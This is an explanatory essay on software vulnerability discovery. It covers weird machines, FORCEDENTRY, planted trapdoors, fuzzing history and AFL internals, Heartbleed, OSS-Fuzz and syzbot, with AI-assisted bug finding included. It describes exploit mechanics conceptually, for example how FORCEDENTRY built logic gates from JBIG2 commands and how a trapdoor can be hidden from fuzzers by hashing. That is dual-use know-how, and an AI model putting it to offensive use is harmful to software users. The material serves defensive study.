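Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* formalizes this idea. The programmer has in mind an intended machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can take on vastly more configurations. Some configurations represent a state of the intended machine, others occur briefly during transitions between states, and the rest are weird states. If a bug puts the computer into a weird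 state, the program keeps applying its normal rules to data for which they make no sense, and each further input acts as an instruction for a "weird machine". Dullien defines an exploit as a program for this weird machine that breaks a security property.

He illustrated it with a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each paired with a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns its secret and deletes the pair. He wrote two versions that do the same job, one with a plain array and one with linked lists, in which each record holds a password, a secret and the address of the next record. He then supposed that an attacker could flip one bit of memory whenever the attacker chooses.

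In the linked-list version, the attacker first stores and retrieves a few pairs so that his own records sit next to the victim's. He then flips the last bit of an address so that it points one cell too far. The server starts reading the next record one cell late, so it treats the attacker's secret as a password and the victim's password as an address. The attacker sends his own secret as the password. The server accepts it, frees the misread record and, in doing so, overwrites the victim's password with the number 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the victim's secret.

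The array version gives the attacker no comparable advantage. Dullien proved that an attacker with the bit flip does no better than one without it who makes at most 10,000 extra attempts, a tiny number compared with the 2^32 possible passwords. Honest users would get the same answers from both versions, so testing the answers could not distinguish the versions.

The FORCEDENTRY attackers built a much larger weird machine. The JBIG2 decoder adds up the number of symbols in a file with a 32-bit counter, and the attackers' file pushed the total past the maximum, so it wrapped around to a small number. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory and wrote past the end. The attackers had arranged the memory so that this overwrote the recorded page height with a huge value, which let drawing commands reach far outside the page. JBIG2 commands can combine areas of an image bit by bit with AND,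 OR, XOR and XNOR. AND and XOR are enough to build a NAND gate, and NAND gates are enough to build any digital circuit. With more than 70,000 commands, the attackers built a small computer with registers and a 64-bit adder, and used it to search the phone's memory and prepare the escape from the sandbox.

This makes it hard to dismiss a bug as harmless. Dullien listed memory errors in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server that attackers or researchers managed to exploit after much of the security community had thought it impossible.

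### A trapdoor with one key

In all these cases the bugs were accidents, but an adversary who helps to write the software can plant one and choose how rarely it is triggered. Irvine imagined a login system that grants full control to anyone who enters the name "Evl1fMRY" and the password "23Bd-4u!". The code that recognizes them is in the sound card's driver, which watches the keyboard, and the adversary disguised both strings so that nobody could find them by searching the code.

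Eight characters allow about 10^19 names and as many passwords, so a tester who knows only the interface would have to search about 10^38 combinations, while the adversary, who knows the right one, needs one attempt. Irvine estimated that a billion machines, each trying 10 million combinations a second, would need 10^14 years. In the terms of the previous section, the trapdoor's rate E_i is about 10^−38, and a year of testing on all those machines would have roughly one chance in 10^14 of finding it. An engineer who suspected a trapdoor before such tests should suspect it just as strongly after them.

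Reading the code helps, but it can miss deliberately planted flaws. Irvine reported that a team in the 1960s told an operating system's developers that it had planted something in their code, and the developers could not find it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described a trapdoor he had inserted through the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The trapdoor left no trace in the source code of either Unix or the compiler. Irvine recommended relying much less on testing the finished product, and called for controls on who may change the code, reviews at every stage, and an enforcement mechanism small enough to analyze completely.

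### When the argument weakens

Having fewer exploitable bugs helps the defender. Anderson considered a case where only 1% of a system's million bugs affect security. Paddy, the attacker, then needs 100,000 hours of testing to find one, which he can get from 100 volunteers. With only ten such bugs, he would need 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous testing on one machine. Anderson therefore saw a possible solution in a security-critical core small enough for people to find all its bugs, though he doubted that vendors would build one, because it would make life harder for application developers. Reducing the code that attackers can reach has a similar effect. After the FORCEDENTRY exploit, Apple restricted the image formats that a message could reach and moved GIF decoding into a stronger sandbox.

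Bugs may also share a cause. Anderson noted that if half of the security bugs are stack overflows, a new compiler might remove them all at once, rather than one by one as debugging does. Shared causes can also help attackers. The processors that banks use to protect PINs had existed for about twenty years when researchers published the first attacks on them in late 2000. Many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

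Gaynor argued in *The worst truism in information security* that defenders win when breaking in costs more than it pays, even if the system can still be broken into. Containment, such as a sandbox, helps by reducing what an attacker gains or by forcing the attacker to find further bugs. This works well against attackers who want money, but less well against a government that wants a particular person's messages. The example also assumes an attacker willing to put in the 1,000 hours, and field records are needed to show how often anyone does.

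A large enough search might exhaust the supply of bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled a program with N vulnerabilities, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently. The attacker is left with an expected

A × (N − D)/N

that the defender has missed. Applied to Anderson's example, with N at one million, the formula gives these results when better tools speed up both sides equally:

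| Speed-up for both sides | Attacker finds | Defender finds | Attacker's bugs the defender missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 90 |
| 500 | 500 | 500,000 | 250 |
| 900 | 900 | 900,000 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Better tools thus help the attacker until the defender has found half of the bugs, and then they help the defender. The model assumes that no one adds new bugs and that each search runs at a constant speed until it finishes. If the defender instead samples at random, the peak comes at a speed-up of 1,000, and some bugs always remain.

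Evidence is mixed on whether real searches eventually stop finding new bugs. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) described the rate of discovery as proportional to t^−α. The k/t law corresponds to α = 1. For simple fuzzers, which test a program with many randomly altered inputs, they took α to be between 2 and 4, so the total levels off within months. For people submitting bugs for rewards, α was about 0.4, so searching ten times as long finds about four times as many bugs. This may be partly because new people with different skills keep joining. They concluded that faster but less creative tools are better for cleaning up software before release, since more creative ones may keep finding vulnerabilities for years.

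It also matters how often attackers and defenders find the same bugs. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported a model in which they share 9% of their bugs in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If so, defenders of mature software rarely fix the bugs that attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that automated tools might overlap more than people do in the bugs they find, which would favor the defender.

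The analysis so far treats a bug as fixed as soon as someone finds it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicted that attackers will concentrate on older software whose flaws defenders can find but cannot reliably patch. Open source projects already have a backlog of unpatched flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reported that Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities, of which 75 had been patched by May 22, 2026. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down.

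## Experiments with generated inputs: how fuzzing works and what limits it

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other signs of error. These inputs differ from both those that ordinary users send and those that an attacker would carefully construct. Fuzzing experiments therefore give some idea of how many bugs lie just outside ordinary use, and which bugs stay hidden even after billions of tries.

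### Random characters

One stormy night in the fall of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was using his office Unix system over a phone line. The storm scrambled some of his typing, and he was surprised that the stray characters crashed common programs. He turned the problem into a project for his graduate course on operating systems.

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, fed random characters to 88 standard programs, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on six versions of Unix. They used 12 kinds of stream, which varied in length (up to 100,000 characters) and in whether they included control characters or the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. A script looked for the memory dump that Unix leaves after a crash. If a program kept running without responding, the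 testers usually waited five more minutes before counting it as hung. They did not check whether the output was correct.

On each system, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, had the lowest rate, with 12 failures in 49 programs. The programs that failed included vi and emacs, the most popular screen editors of the time.

Many programs failed from buffer overflows because they copied input up to an expected character without checking its length. The worm that Robert Morris released on the internet that fall exploited a mistake of this kind to get into machines. Other programs ignored error codes, or treated characters as signed numbers, which turned an unusual character into a negative table index.

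The crash of csh, a program that runs a user's typed commands, had a subtler cause. In csh, "!o%8f" means "repeat my last command that began with o%8f". When csh found no such command, it put the text into an error message and passed the message to a printing function, which treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number eight characters wide. There was no number to print, and one version of csh crashed. The researchers then changed the 8 to 888888888 by hand, and most versions printed spaces without end. Attackers later used the same kind of mistake to take over servers. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), which used the original tools to look for bugs in Ubuntu Linux, called the early papers "very prescient" about the exploits of the following decade.

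### Three decades of repeats

Miller's group repeated the experiment in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2020. For programs with windows and menus, they sent random but valid key presses and mouse clicks, which a user could have produced.

| Year | Programs tested | Share that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line programs on six Unix systems | 24.5–33.3% |
| 1995 | Command-line programs on seven commercial Unix systems | 15–43% |
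| 1995 | Command-line programs from Linux and from GNU | 9% and 6% |
| 1995 | Graphical programs on Unix | 26% |
| 2000 | Graphical programs on Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 | 45% and 64% |
| 2006 | 135 command-line programs on macOS | 7% |
| 2006 | 30 graphical programs on macOS | 73% |
| 2020 | Command-line programs on Linux, macOS and FreeBSD | 12%, 16% and 19% |

Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found in *Fuzz Revisited* that the three commercial systems they retested had improved but still had many of the bugs reported in 1990. The freely distributed GNU and Linux programs failed much less often than the commercial ones. No network service crashed, but this may reflect a weak test as much as reliable services, because random bytes rarely get far into a network protocol.

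The macOS figures come from *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, by Miller, Cooksey and Moore. After years of published studies and free tools, they had expected excellent results from the command-line programs, but were disappointed that these did no better than the Linux and GNU programs of 1995.

Failure rates were higher again in 2020. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) concluded that reliability had at least not improved. Part of the rise comes from a harder test, with inputs of up to 100 million characters, a thousand times the earlier maximum. Three of the nine Linux failures needed more than a million characters, and without them the Linux rate is 8%, about the same as in 1995.

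The bugs were often basic. The parser generator bison hung on an input consisting of a single carriage return. A program called checknr kept a list with room for 100 entries and never checked whether it was full, a mistake apparently dating from 1994. Five programs that had failed in earlier studies failed again, but none for the same reason as before. Programmers had evidently fixed some of the old bugs, while new code and previously untested code contained others.

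In the latest round, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) compared ten Linux programs with new versions that AI agents had written from the manuals. It found 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. One crash, in the human-written command shell dash, came from using a signed character as a table index, which was among the causes in the original study. Another came from a bug that Miller's group had already described in the 2020 study, in a library for editing typed commands.

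### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random characters seldom get past a program's first checks. When Miller's group tested graphical Unix programs in 1995, completely random messages mostly exercised the code that checks the message format. As the researchers made the messages more valid, the tests reached deeper code and found more bugs. But somebody has to describe the valid format, which is a lot of work for a large program.

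Coverage-guided fuzzing learns much of the format by trial and error. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and makes further changes to them. The best-known tool is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which now has a widely used successor, AFL++. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as small pictures for an image decoder. The fuzzer puts them in a queue.
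2. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and trims it, cutting out whatever makes no difference to the path the program takes.
3. It makes many altered copies by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, and deleting or repeating blocks.
4. It runs the program on each copy. Beforehand, a special compiler has added instrumentation, extra code that records which branches the program takes.
5. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine.
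6. If the program did something new, the fuzzer adds the input to the queue. Otherwise it throws the input away, and it then goes back to step 2.

AFL's documentation, *Technical details*, gives the instrumentation in three lines of code. The compiler assigns a random number to each branch point. When the program moves from one point to the next, the added code combines their numbers into a position in a 64-kilobyte table and adds one to the count there, so each count tracks moves from one particular point to another.

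Suppose the first run goes through points A, B, C, D and E in order, and the next goes A, B, C, A, E. The second run contains two new steps, C to A and A to E, so the fuzzer keeps its input. A third run that goes around the loop A, B, C three times and then on to D and E contains no new step. But AFL also groups the number of times each step occurs into the ranges 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. The step from A to B now occurs three times, which is a new range for that step, so the fuzzer keeps this input too. The ranges stop the queue from filling up with inputs that differ only in whether a loop ran 50 or 51 times. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the queue for most programs grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs.

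### Guessing four bytes

This feedback is useful when, for example, a program rejects any file whose first four bytes are not "RIFF", the label at the start of some sound and video files. Four bytes can hold 2^32 values, so blind guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about five days at 10,000 tries a second.

Now suppose the program compares the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A file that starts with "R" gets one comparison further than a file that starts with "Q", so it takes a new branch and the fuzzer keeps it. The fuzzer then tries values for the second byte while leaving the "R" in place. Each byte takes about 256 tries, so all four take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or a tenth of a second. A real fuzzer isn't told which bytes matter. If it changes one of 1,000 bytes at random each time, it needs about a million tries, which still takes less than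 two minutes.

The shortcut disappears if the program loads all four bytes as one number and compares them in a single operation. "RIFX" then fails in the same way as "QQQQ", so the fuzzer is back to guessing among 4.3 billion values. Testers can give the fuzzer a dictionary of expected words, as Shafique and colleagues did, or have the compiler split the comparison into single bytes. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) also describes white-box fuzzing, which analyzes the conditions along a path and uses a solver to enumerate further paths.

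None of this helps much against someone who wants to hide a bug. The adversary who planted Irvine's trapdoor could have the driver hash each input and compare the result with a stored cryptographic hash of the password, a scrambled value from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. A nearly correct password would then produce a completely different hash, so nothing would indicate to the fuzzer that its guess was close.

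### Harnesses and sanitizers

A harness is a small program that passes the bytes a fuzzer produces to the code under test. For example, it might pass a block of bytes to an image decoder as if it were a file. Code that the harness never calls goes untested, however long the fuzzer runs.

This limit affected the 2026 study. The file viewer `less` needs a terminal, which the AFL++ harness could not provide, so the researchers could test it only with Miller's older tools. Those tools found three memory errors in the human-written version. For the other programs, AFL++ could vary only one source of input at a time, so the researchers ran one campaign that varied the data with no options set and another that varied the options with the data fixed. Neither campaign would find a bug that requires both an unusual option and unusual data.

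Testers also need a way to tell that something has gone wrong. A program that writes one byte past the end of a block of memory often keeps running normally. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler adds to turn these silent errors into visible crashes. The most common one, AddressSanitizer, surrounds each block with forbidden zones and stops the program when it touches one. Its reports are very reliable. Anthropic's researchers sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all were real, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to this kind of check.

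However, a sanitizer detects only the errors it checks for. The British bank's cash machines, which let a thief use his own PIN with somebody else's account number, made no memory errors. Shafique and colleagues reported a similar case in tnftp, a file transfer program. One of their AI agents found that the new version printed a server's replies straight to the user's screen, so a malicious server could send hidden commands that the terminal would execute. This does not crash the program, so a fuzzer that watches for crashes would not report it.

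### The FFmpeg bug

Even with a good harness and a sanitizer, a fuzzer can run a faulty line of code millions of times without triggering the fault. A clear example is a bug in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many services and programs use. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such libraries. Claude Mythos Preview found the bug in 2026, 16 years after it became dangerous.

The bug is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs to look at a neighboring block, but only if both are in the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table of each block's slice number.

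Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg sets every entry to 65,535, which means "no slice here". The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg doesn't cap it. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never gets near 65,535.

An attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices. Slices are numbered from zero, so the last is number 65,535, which is also the reserved value. When a block in that slice checks for a neighbor beyond the edge of the picture, the table holds 65,535 there, so the decoder treats the neighbor as real and part of the same slice. It then writes outside its memory and crashes. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the bug critical, because it lets the attacker write only a few stray bytes and they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

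According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. Any ordinary video reaches that line, but triggering the bug depends on the slice number at that moment, which branch coverage does not record. The decoder takes the same branches for slice 3 as for slice 60,000. AFL also counts how often each branch runs, but its highest range is "128 or more", so it does not favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200.

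The way fuzzers prioritize inputs probably also made the search harder. According to a course chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, AFL++ orders its queue roughly by input size and running time, which favors small, quick files. A frame with 65,536 slices, each with its own header, takes up hundreds of kilobytes. A sanitizer would have caught the stray write immediately, but no fuzzer had produced a file that caused it.

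Changes to code also limit what past tests can show. The reserved value dates from 2003, when a programmer added the H.264 decoder, but the possible collision was harmless until a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Testing before the rewrite could not have found the vulnerability, and the results were no evidence about the rewritten code.

### Inputs that coverage throws away

Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, tested how well coverage picks out dangerous inputs. They collected 160 JavaScript programs that had triggered vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and mixed them with about 3,000 harmless ones. They then went through the collection as a fuzzer would, keeping a program only if it increased coverage. On average over ten runs, they kept about 35 of the 160 dangerous programs (22%) and about 1,400 of the harmless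 ones (nearly half).

The reason is similar to that in the FFmpeg case. To run JavaScript quickly, V8 compiles frequently run functions into faster code based on guesses about their data. It also periodically reorganizes memory. In one of the bugs, a function that called itself repeatedly made V8 switch to the faster code partway through. V8 then kept a value of the wrong type and crashed when it reorganized memory. If a fuzzer has already covered compilation, switching and memory reorganization in separate runs, an input that combines them in a dangerous order reaches no new code.

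This experiment somewhat overstates the problem. A real fuzzer saves every input that causes a crash, whether or not it reaches new code, so it would have kept the 160 programs that crashed the engine. The problem arises earlier, when the fuzzer discards inputs that are one or two changes away from a crash. The experiment did not measure how often that happens, but it does show that new coverage is a poor sign of danger in V8.

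### Diminishing returns

Running more computers only partly makes up for poor guidance. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this in *Fuzzing*, using more than four years of processor time to run two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, on almost 300 open source programs. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time is much harder, because each additional one takes exponentially more work. Böhme and Falk compared this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few new cards come easily and each further one takes longer to turn up.

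The k/t law predicts the same pattern, because it implies that the number of bugs found after t tests grows like k log t. Finding b more bugs therefore means multiplying the number of tests by e^(b/k). If k = 100, then 100 more bugs take 2.7 times as many tests, 200 more take 7.4 times as many, and 500 more take 148 times as many. Böhme and Falk found that the testing needed to find more bugs also grows exponentially for coverage-guided fuzzers, which might have escaped the law because they keep changing the distribution of their inputs as they learn.

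These costs do not keep attackers out. Suppose a defender has run t tests and fixed every bug they triggered, and an attacker then runs the same fuzzer for a fraction ε of that number of tests. With the k/r spread of bug rates, the number of bugs that the attacker finds and the defender missed is on average

∫ (k/r) × exp(−rt) × (1 − exp(−εrt)) dr = k log(1 + ε).

Here exp(−rt) is the chance that the defender missed a bug with rate r, and the last factor is the chance that the attacker finds it. With k = 100, an attacker can expect to find about one new bug by doing 1% of the defender's work, and 69 by doing as much work as the defender.

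Unfixed bugs slow the search further. Most fuzzers end a run when the program crashes, so a bug that is triggered often can keep them from reaching code that runs after it. The blog Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers ran eight fuzzers on JasPer, an image library, most of them more than 1,500 times. The fuzzers found 77 distinct bugs and hit the same ones repeatedly, because the researchers did not fix any during the experiment.

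### When a campaign finds nothing

Ganguly and Menzies ran standard fuzzers on V8 for several weeks of processor time without a crash, which is a common outcome for well-tested software. Such a result can't prove that a program has no vulnerabilities, but Böhme (2018) showed in *STADS* how to get a useful number from it.

His idea comes from ecology. A biologist who samples insects in a rain forest will miss many rare species, but can estimate how many from the species that turned up only once. Böhme treats each generated input as an insect and each kind of program behavior, such as a particular path through the code, as a species. Let p_i be the chance that one input belongs to species i. After n inputs, the chance that the next one belongs to a species not seen before is

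U = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

The tester does not know the p_i. But the expected number of species seen exactly once, f1, is Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing it by n gives almost the same sum as U, so

U ≈ f1/n.

This is the same quantity as the failure rate after t tests in the theory of debugging, with species in place of bugs.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a billion inputs and found 12,000 paths, of which 400 turned up only once. Then U is about 400 in a billion, so roughly one input in 2.5 million will take a new path. If f2, the number of paths seen exactly twice, is 100, the related formula f1²/(2 × f2) suggests that at least 800 paths remain undiscovered.

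If the tester counts each kind of crash as a species, U is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a first crash. A client can then ask for that chance to be below, say, one in 100 million, and the tester can estimate how many more inputs this will take. Böhme checked the estimates in a total of 8.2 months of AFL campaigns on six programs. They were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, even though AFL violates the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution.

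The estimate applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer with the same harness, and only to errors that the tester's checks can detect. Someone who has read FFmpeg's code can write a file with 65,536 slices on the first attempt, however small U is. A campaign that finds no errors is therefore good evidence that an attacker with the same tools and a similar budget will find little, but weak evidence about an attacker who works differently.

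Two fuzzers can find very different crashes. In the 2026 study, Shafique and colleagues could run both Miller's original tools and AFL++ on nine pairs of programs. The original tools found four crashes and AFL++ found ten, with none in common.

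## What continuous fuzzing found in mature software

SQLite, a database engine included in most phones and browsers, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs. Its tests take every branch of the core code in both directions. In 2015 Michal Zalewski, the Google security researcher who wrote the fuzzer AFL, ran it on SQLite with some sample queries and a list of SQL keywords, and it produced about 20 inputs that crashed SQLite.

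The fuzzer AFL came out in late 2013 and soon found memory errors in widely used image libraries. In September 2014, Shellshock became public. This bug, about 25 years old, was in the Unix shell bash and let attackers run commands on many web servers. After the first patches appeared, AFL's creator, Michal Zalewski, ran it on the same parsing code and found two more bugs, one of which also let attackers run commands.

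### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added heartbeats, short messages that let one computer check that another is still there. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL copied as many bytes as the sender had stated, without checking how many had arrived. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords or the site's private key. The attacker could repeat this at will without leaving a trace in ordinary logs.

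The bug, known as Heartbleed, was public by April 7, 2014, just over two years after the release. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of exposed web servers at about two million.

Users had no reason to notice Heartbleed. Ordinary clients state the correct payload length, so their traffic never triggered the bug. When an attacker triggered it, the server normally sent a well-formed reply and kept running. A test that sent a valid heartbeat and checked the reply would have passed. OpenSSL also kept its own pool of used memory blocks, which made a crash from a stray read even less likely.

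Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, is easy to trigger. If a heartbeat message carries only a few bytes, nearly all of the 65,536 possible values of its length field are too large, so a fuzzer that changes that field at random will almost always cause a stray read. To find the bug, the fuzzer needs only a harness that reaches the heartbeat code and a sanitizer that detects the read. In 2015 the German journalist Hanno Böck wrote a small program that made the vulnerable version of OpenSSL exchange messages with itself, with one message replaced by the fuzzer's bytes. With AddressSanitizer switched on, AFL found Heartbleed in about six hours. In an exercise in Google's libFuzzer tutorial, the fuzzer finds it within seconds. Both tests used a version already known to be faulty, so these times leave out the work of deciding which of the library's thousands of functions to fuzz.

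### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open source projects, in December 2016, partly because of Heartbleed. A project's maintainers supply build instructions and one or more harnesses. OSS-Fuzz builds the current code, usually once a day, and runs several coverage-guided fuzzers on it with sanitizers. When an input causes a crash, the service files a report and saves the input, then reruns it on later versions until the crash stops. A report becomes public 30 days after the fix, or after 90 days if nobody fixes the bug.

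Google's OSS-Fuzz ran about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects in its early period, according to Böhme. Google (2018) counted over 9,000 reported bugs in just under two years. By May 2025, the date of the latest full totals on its project page, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

Many of the bugs were old. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) examined 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and traced 8,114 of them to the change that introduced the bug. Of these bugs, 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. The median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, but developers typically took only two days to fix a bug once it was reported. These medians cover only bugs that the fuzzers found and the researchers could trace, so bugs the fuzzers still miss may be much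 older.

### How discovery rates change

Shirai and colleagues followed 878 projects, each with at least 365 coverage reports, through about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. For nearly all projects, a session is one day's run. The fuzzers found a bug in 36% of the projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The share fell below 5% at the 26th session and then settled at a median of 2.19%, declining only slightly over the next 2,000 or so sessions.

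Only the first step of this decline fits the k/t law, under which the second session should find about half as many bugs as the first. If the law held from those two sessions onward, the share would be between 1% and 2% at the 26th session and a few hundredths of a percent at the 1,000th. Instead, long-enrolled projects still average about one day with a new bug in every 46.

This is probably because the law describes a program that changes only when someone fixes it, while these projects keep adding code. In sessions that found a bug, the share of the code that the fuzzers covered had risen 52% of the time and fallen 28%. In sessions that found nothing, it had usually stayed the same. Shirai and colleagues think coverage falls when projects add a lot of code that the existing inputs do not reach.

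Keller and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. Bug reports became less frequent over time in 532 of 562 projects. When the researchers excluded bugs older than a project's first report, the decline remained in only 278 of 536, about what chance would produce. Fuzzing therefore seems to have found a stock of old bugs while new ones kept appearing. The second comparison somewhat understates fuzzing's benefit, because a project has no new bugs on the day it enrolls and its code usually grows afterwards, both of which tend to raise the number of new bugs over time.

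Bug discovery does not always decline smoothly. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that periods with few new bugs often ended in large spikes, which could surprise developers.

### New harnesses for old code

A low discovery rate may only mean that the fuzzers have run out of new code they can reach. Shirai and colleagues found that the encryption library Mbed TLS kept growing over 2,247 coverage reports, while the number of lines the fuzzers executed hardly changed. In the typical project, the share of code that the fuzzers covered had almost no relation to how long the project had been enrolled.

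Writing a harness takes time and knowledge of the library, so many functions have no harness. In 2023 Google began using a language model to write them. The model drafts a harness, corrects it until it compiles, runs it, fixes obvious faults and sorts through the crashes. In November 2024 Google reported that the new harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines in 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage went from 77 lines to 5,434. The fuzzers found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

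One of the 26 vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-9143, had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades. It affects a family of elliptic curves whose arithmetic uses a polynomial that the calling program can supply. A malformed polynomial makes OpenSSL read or write memory out of bounds. Google thinks the existing human-written fuzzing harnesses could not have found the bug, however long they ran. OpenSSL rated its severity as low because the usual protocols don't let an attacker supply such a polynomial.

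A fuzzing harness can miss a vulnerability in the function it tests. In cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, a harness written by the model exposed a vulnerability in a function that already had a human-written harness. According to Google, this happens because the same lines can behave differently under different flags and settings.

Harnesses can also be broken without anyone noticing. In 2026 a project called FuzzingBrain audited harnesses in OSS-Fuzz and repaired faulty ones. According to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, one repair exposed a stray read that had been in OpenSSL's code for the old DES cipher for 25 years. This bug was also of low severity, but until somebody checks the harness, a function with a broken one looks the same in the fuzzing record as a function with no bugs left.

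Sanitizers miss bugs that only produce wrong answers. Google's five-month progress report, *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), gave the example of an OpenSSL bug that lost a carry in a long calculation and produced a wrong number. A fuzzer can find such a bug only if the harness checks the answer, for instance by computing it a second way.

### Syzkaller and the Linux kernel

Google's fuzzer syzkaller tests operating system kernels by generating short programs made of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, such as opening a file. It builds these programs from handwritten descriptions of each call, which determine what code it can reach, much as a harness does. Since 2017, a service called syzbot has run syzkaller on Linux continuously and emailed its reports to the developers. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed by September 2026.

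Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024), in *SyzRetrospector*, measured how long syzbot had been unable to find the bugs it eventually found. For each of 559 bugs, they rebuilt old versions of the kernel and the fuzzer to find the first day syzbot could have triggered it. They found that 68% had been out of reach for some time. On average, a bug was out of reach for 331 days, and syzbot then took another 74 days to find it. These figures probably understate the problem, because they had to leave out about half of their original 1,159 bugs, many of which they could not reproduce.

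A memory leak in the file system nilfs entered the Linux kernel in August 2014, three years before syzbot started. Syzkaller had no descriptions for nilfs until September 20, 2020, when a developer added support for 20 file systems at once. Syzbot found the leak 57 days later. An attacker could have searched nilfs for bugs without waiting for the descriptions.

Other bugs became detectable when kernel developers added a check that turned a silent error into a warning, or when they could use a new sanitizer. Bursey and colleagues attributed four of the eight bugs found around the time developers added a sanitizer for uninitialized memory directly to that addition. Some bugs had been hidden by others that crashed the kernel first, as one would expect from Bishop and Bloomfield's analysis of interacting bugs.

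Yearly counts therefore depend heavily on the work people put into the fuzzer. In the sample, new descriptions allowed syzbot to reach 59 bugs in 2020 and only four in 2022, after work on the descriptions had slowed. More than half of the bugs that syzbot found in 2022 had been introduced that year, compared with 38% in 2020. Bursey and colleagues concluded that syzbot had found most of the old bugs it could reach without major changes, but thought it quite unlikely that syzbot had found most of the old bugs in the kernel.

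### The backlog

Finding bugs has become much easier than fixing them. Bai and colleagues measured a median of 35 days from the first crash to the fix, and a mean of 138. About 13% of the bugs took more than a year to fix, and the slowest took 7.5 years. The median has stayed at about three weeks since 2019, even though the tools for finding bugs have improved. On average, half of the wait passed before anyone posted a first patch. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection, so Adams's problem of faulty fixes remains.

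Counts of unfixed reports differ widely. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) gives a count of more than 1,500 open Linux bugs, while the snapshot Bai and colleagues used a year later contains 364. Fixes alone cannot explain the difference, because the number of fixed bugs rose by fewer than 450 between the two counts. Either syzbot closed many reports without a fix, or the researchers counted different sets of reports.

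Some reports stay open because developers don't think the bugs are worth fixing. In July 2026 the kernel developer Theodore Tso wrote, in a mailing list thread called *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, that the vast majority of syzbot bugs he sees require administrator privileges or a maliciously corrupted disk image, and that nobody who sets his budget worries about such attacks. In a later message, he argued that "not all bugs are worth fixing" and that those who disagree should pay for the work. Tetsuo Handa, who writes patches for syzbot bugs, replied to the first message that an unfixed minor bug in one part of the kernel can stop syzbot from finding a critical bug in another. The finding that some bugs mask others supports Handa, though it doesn't settle who should pay.

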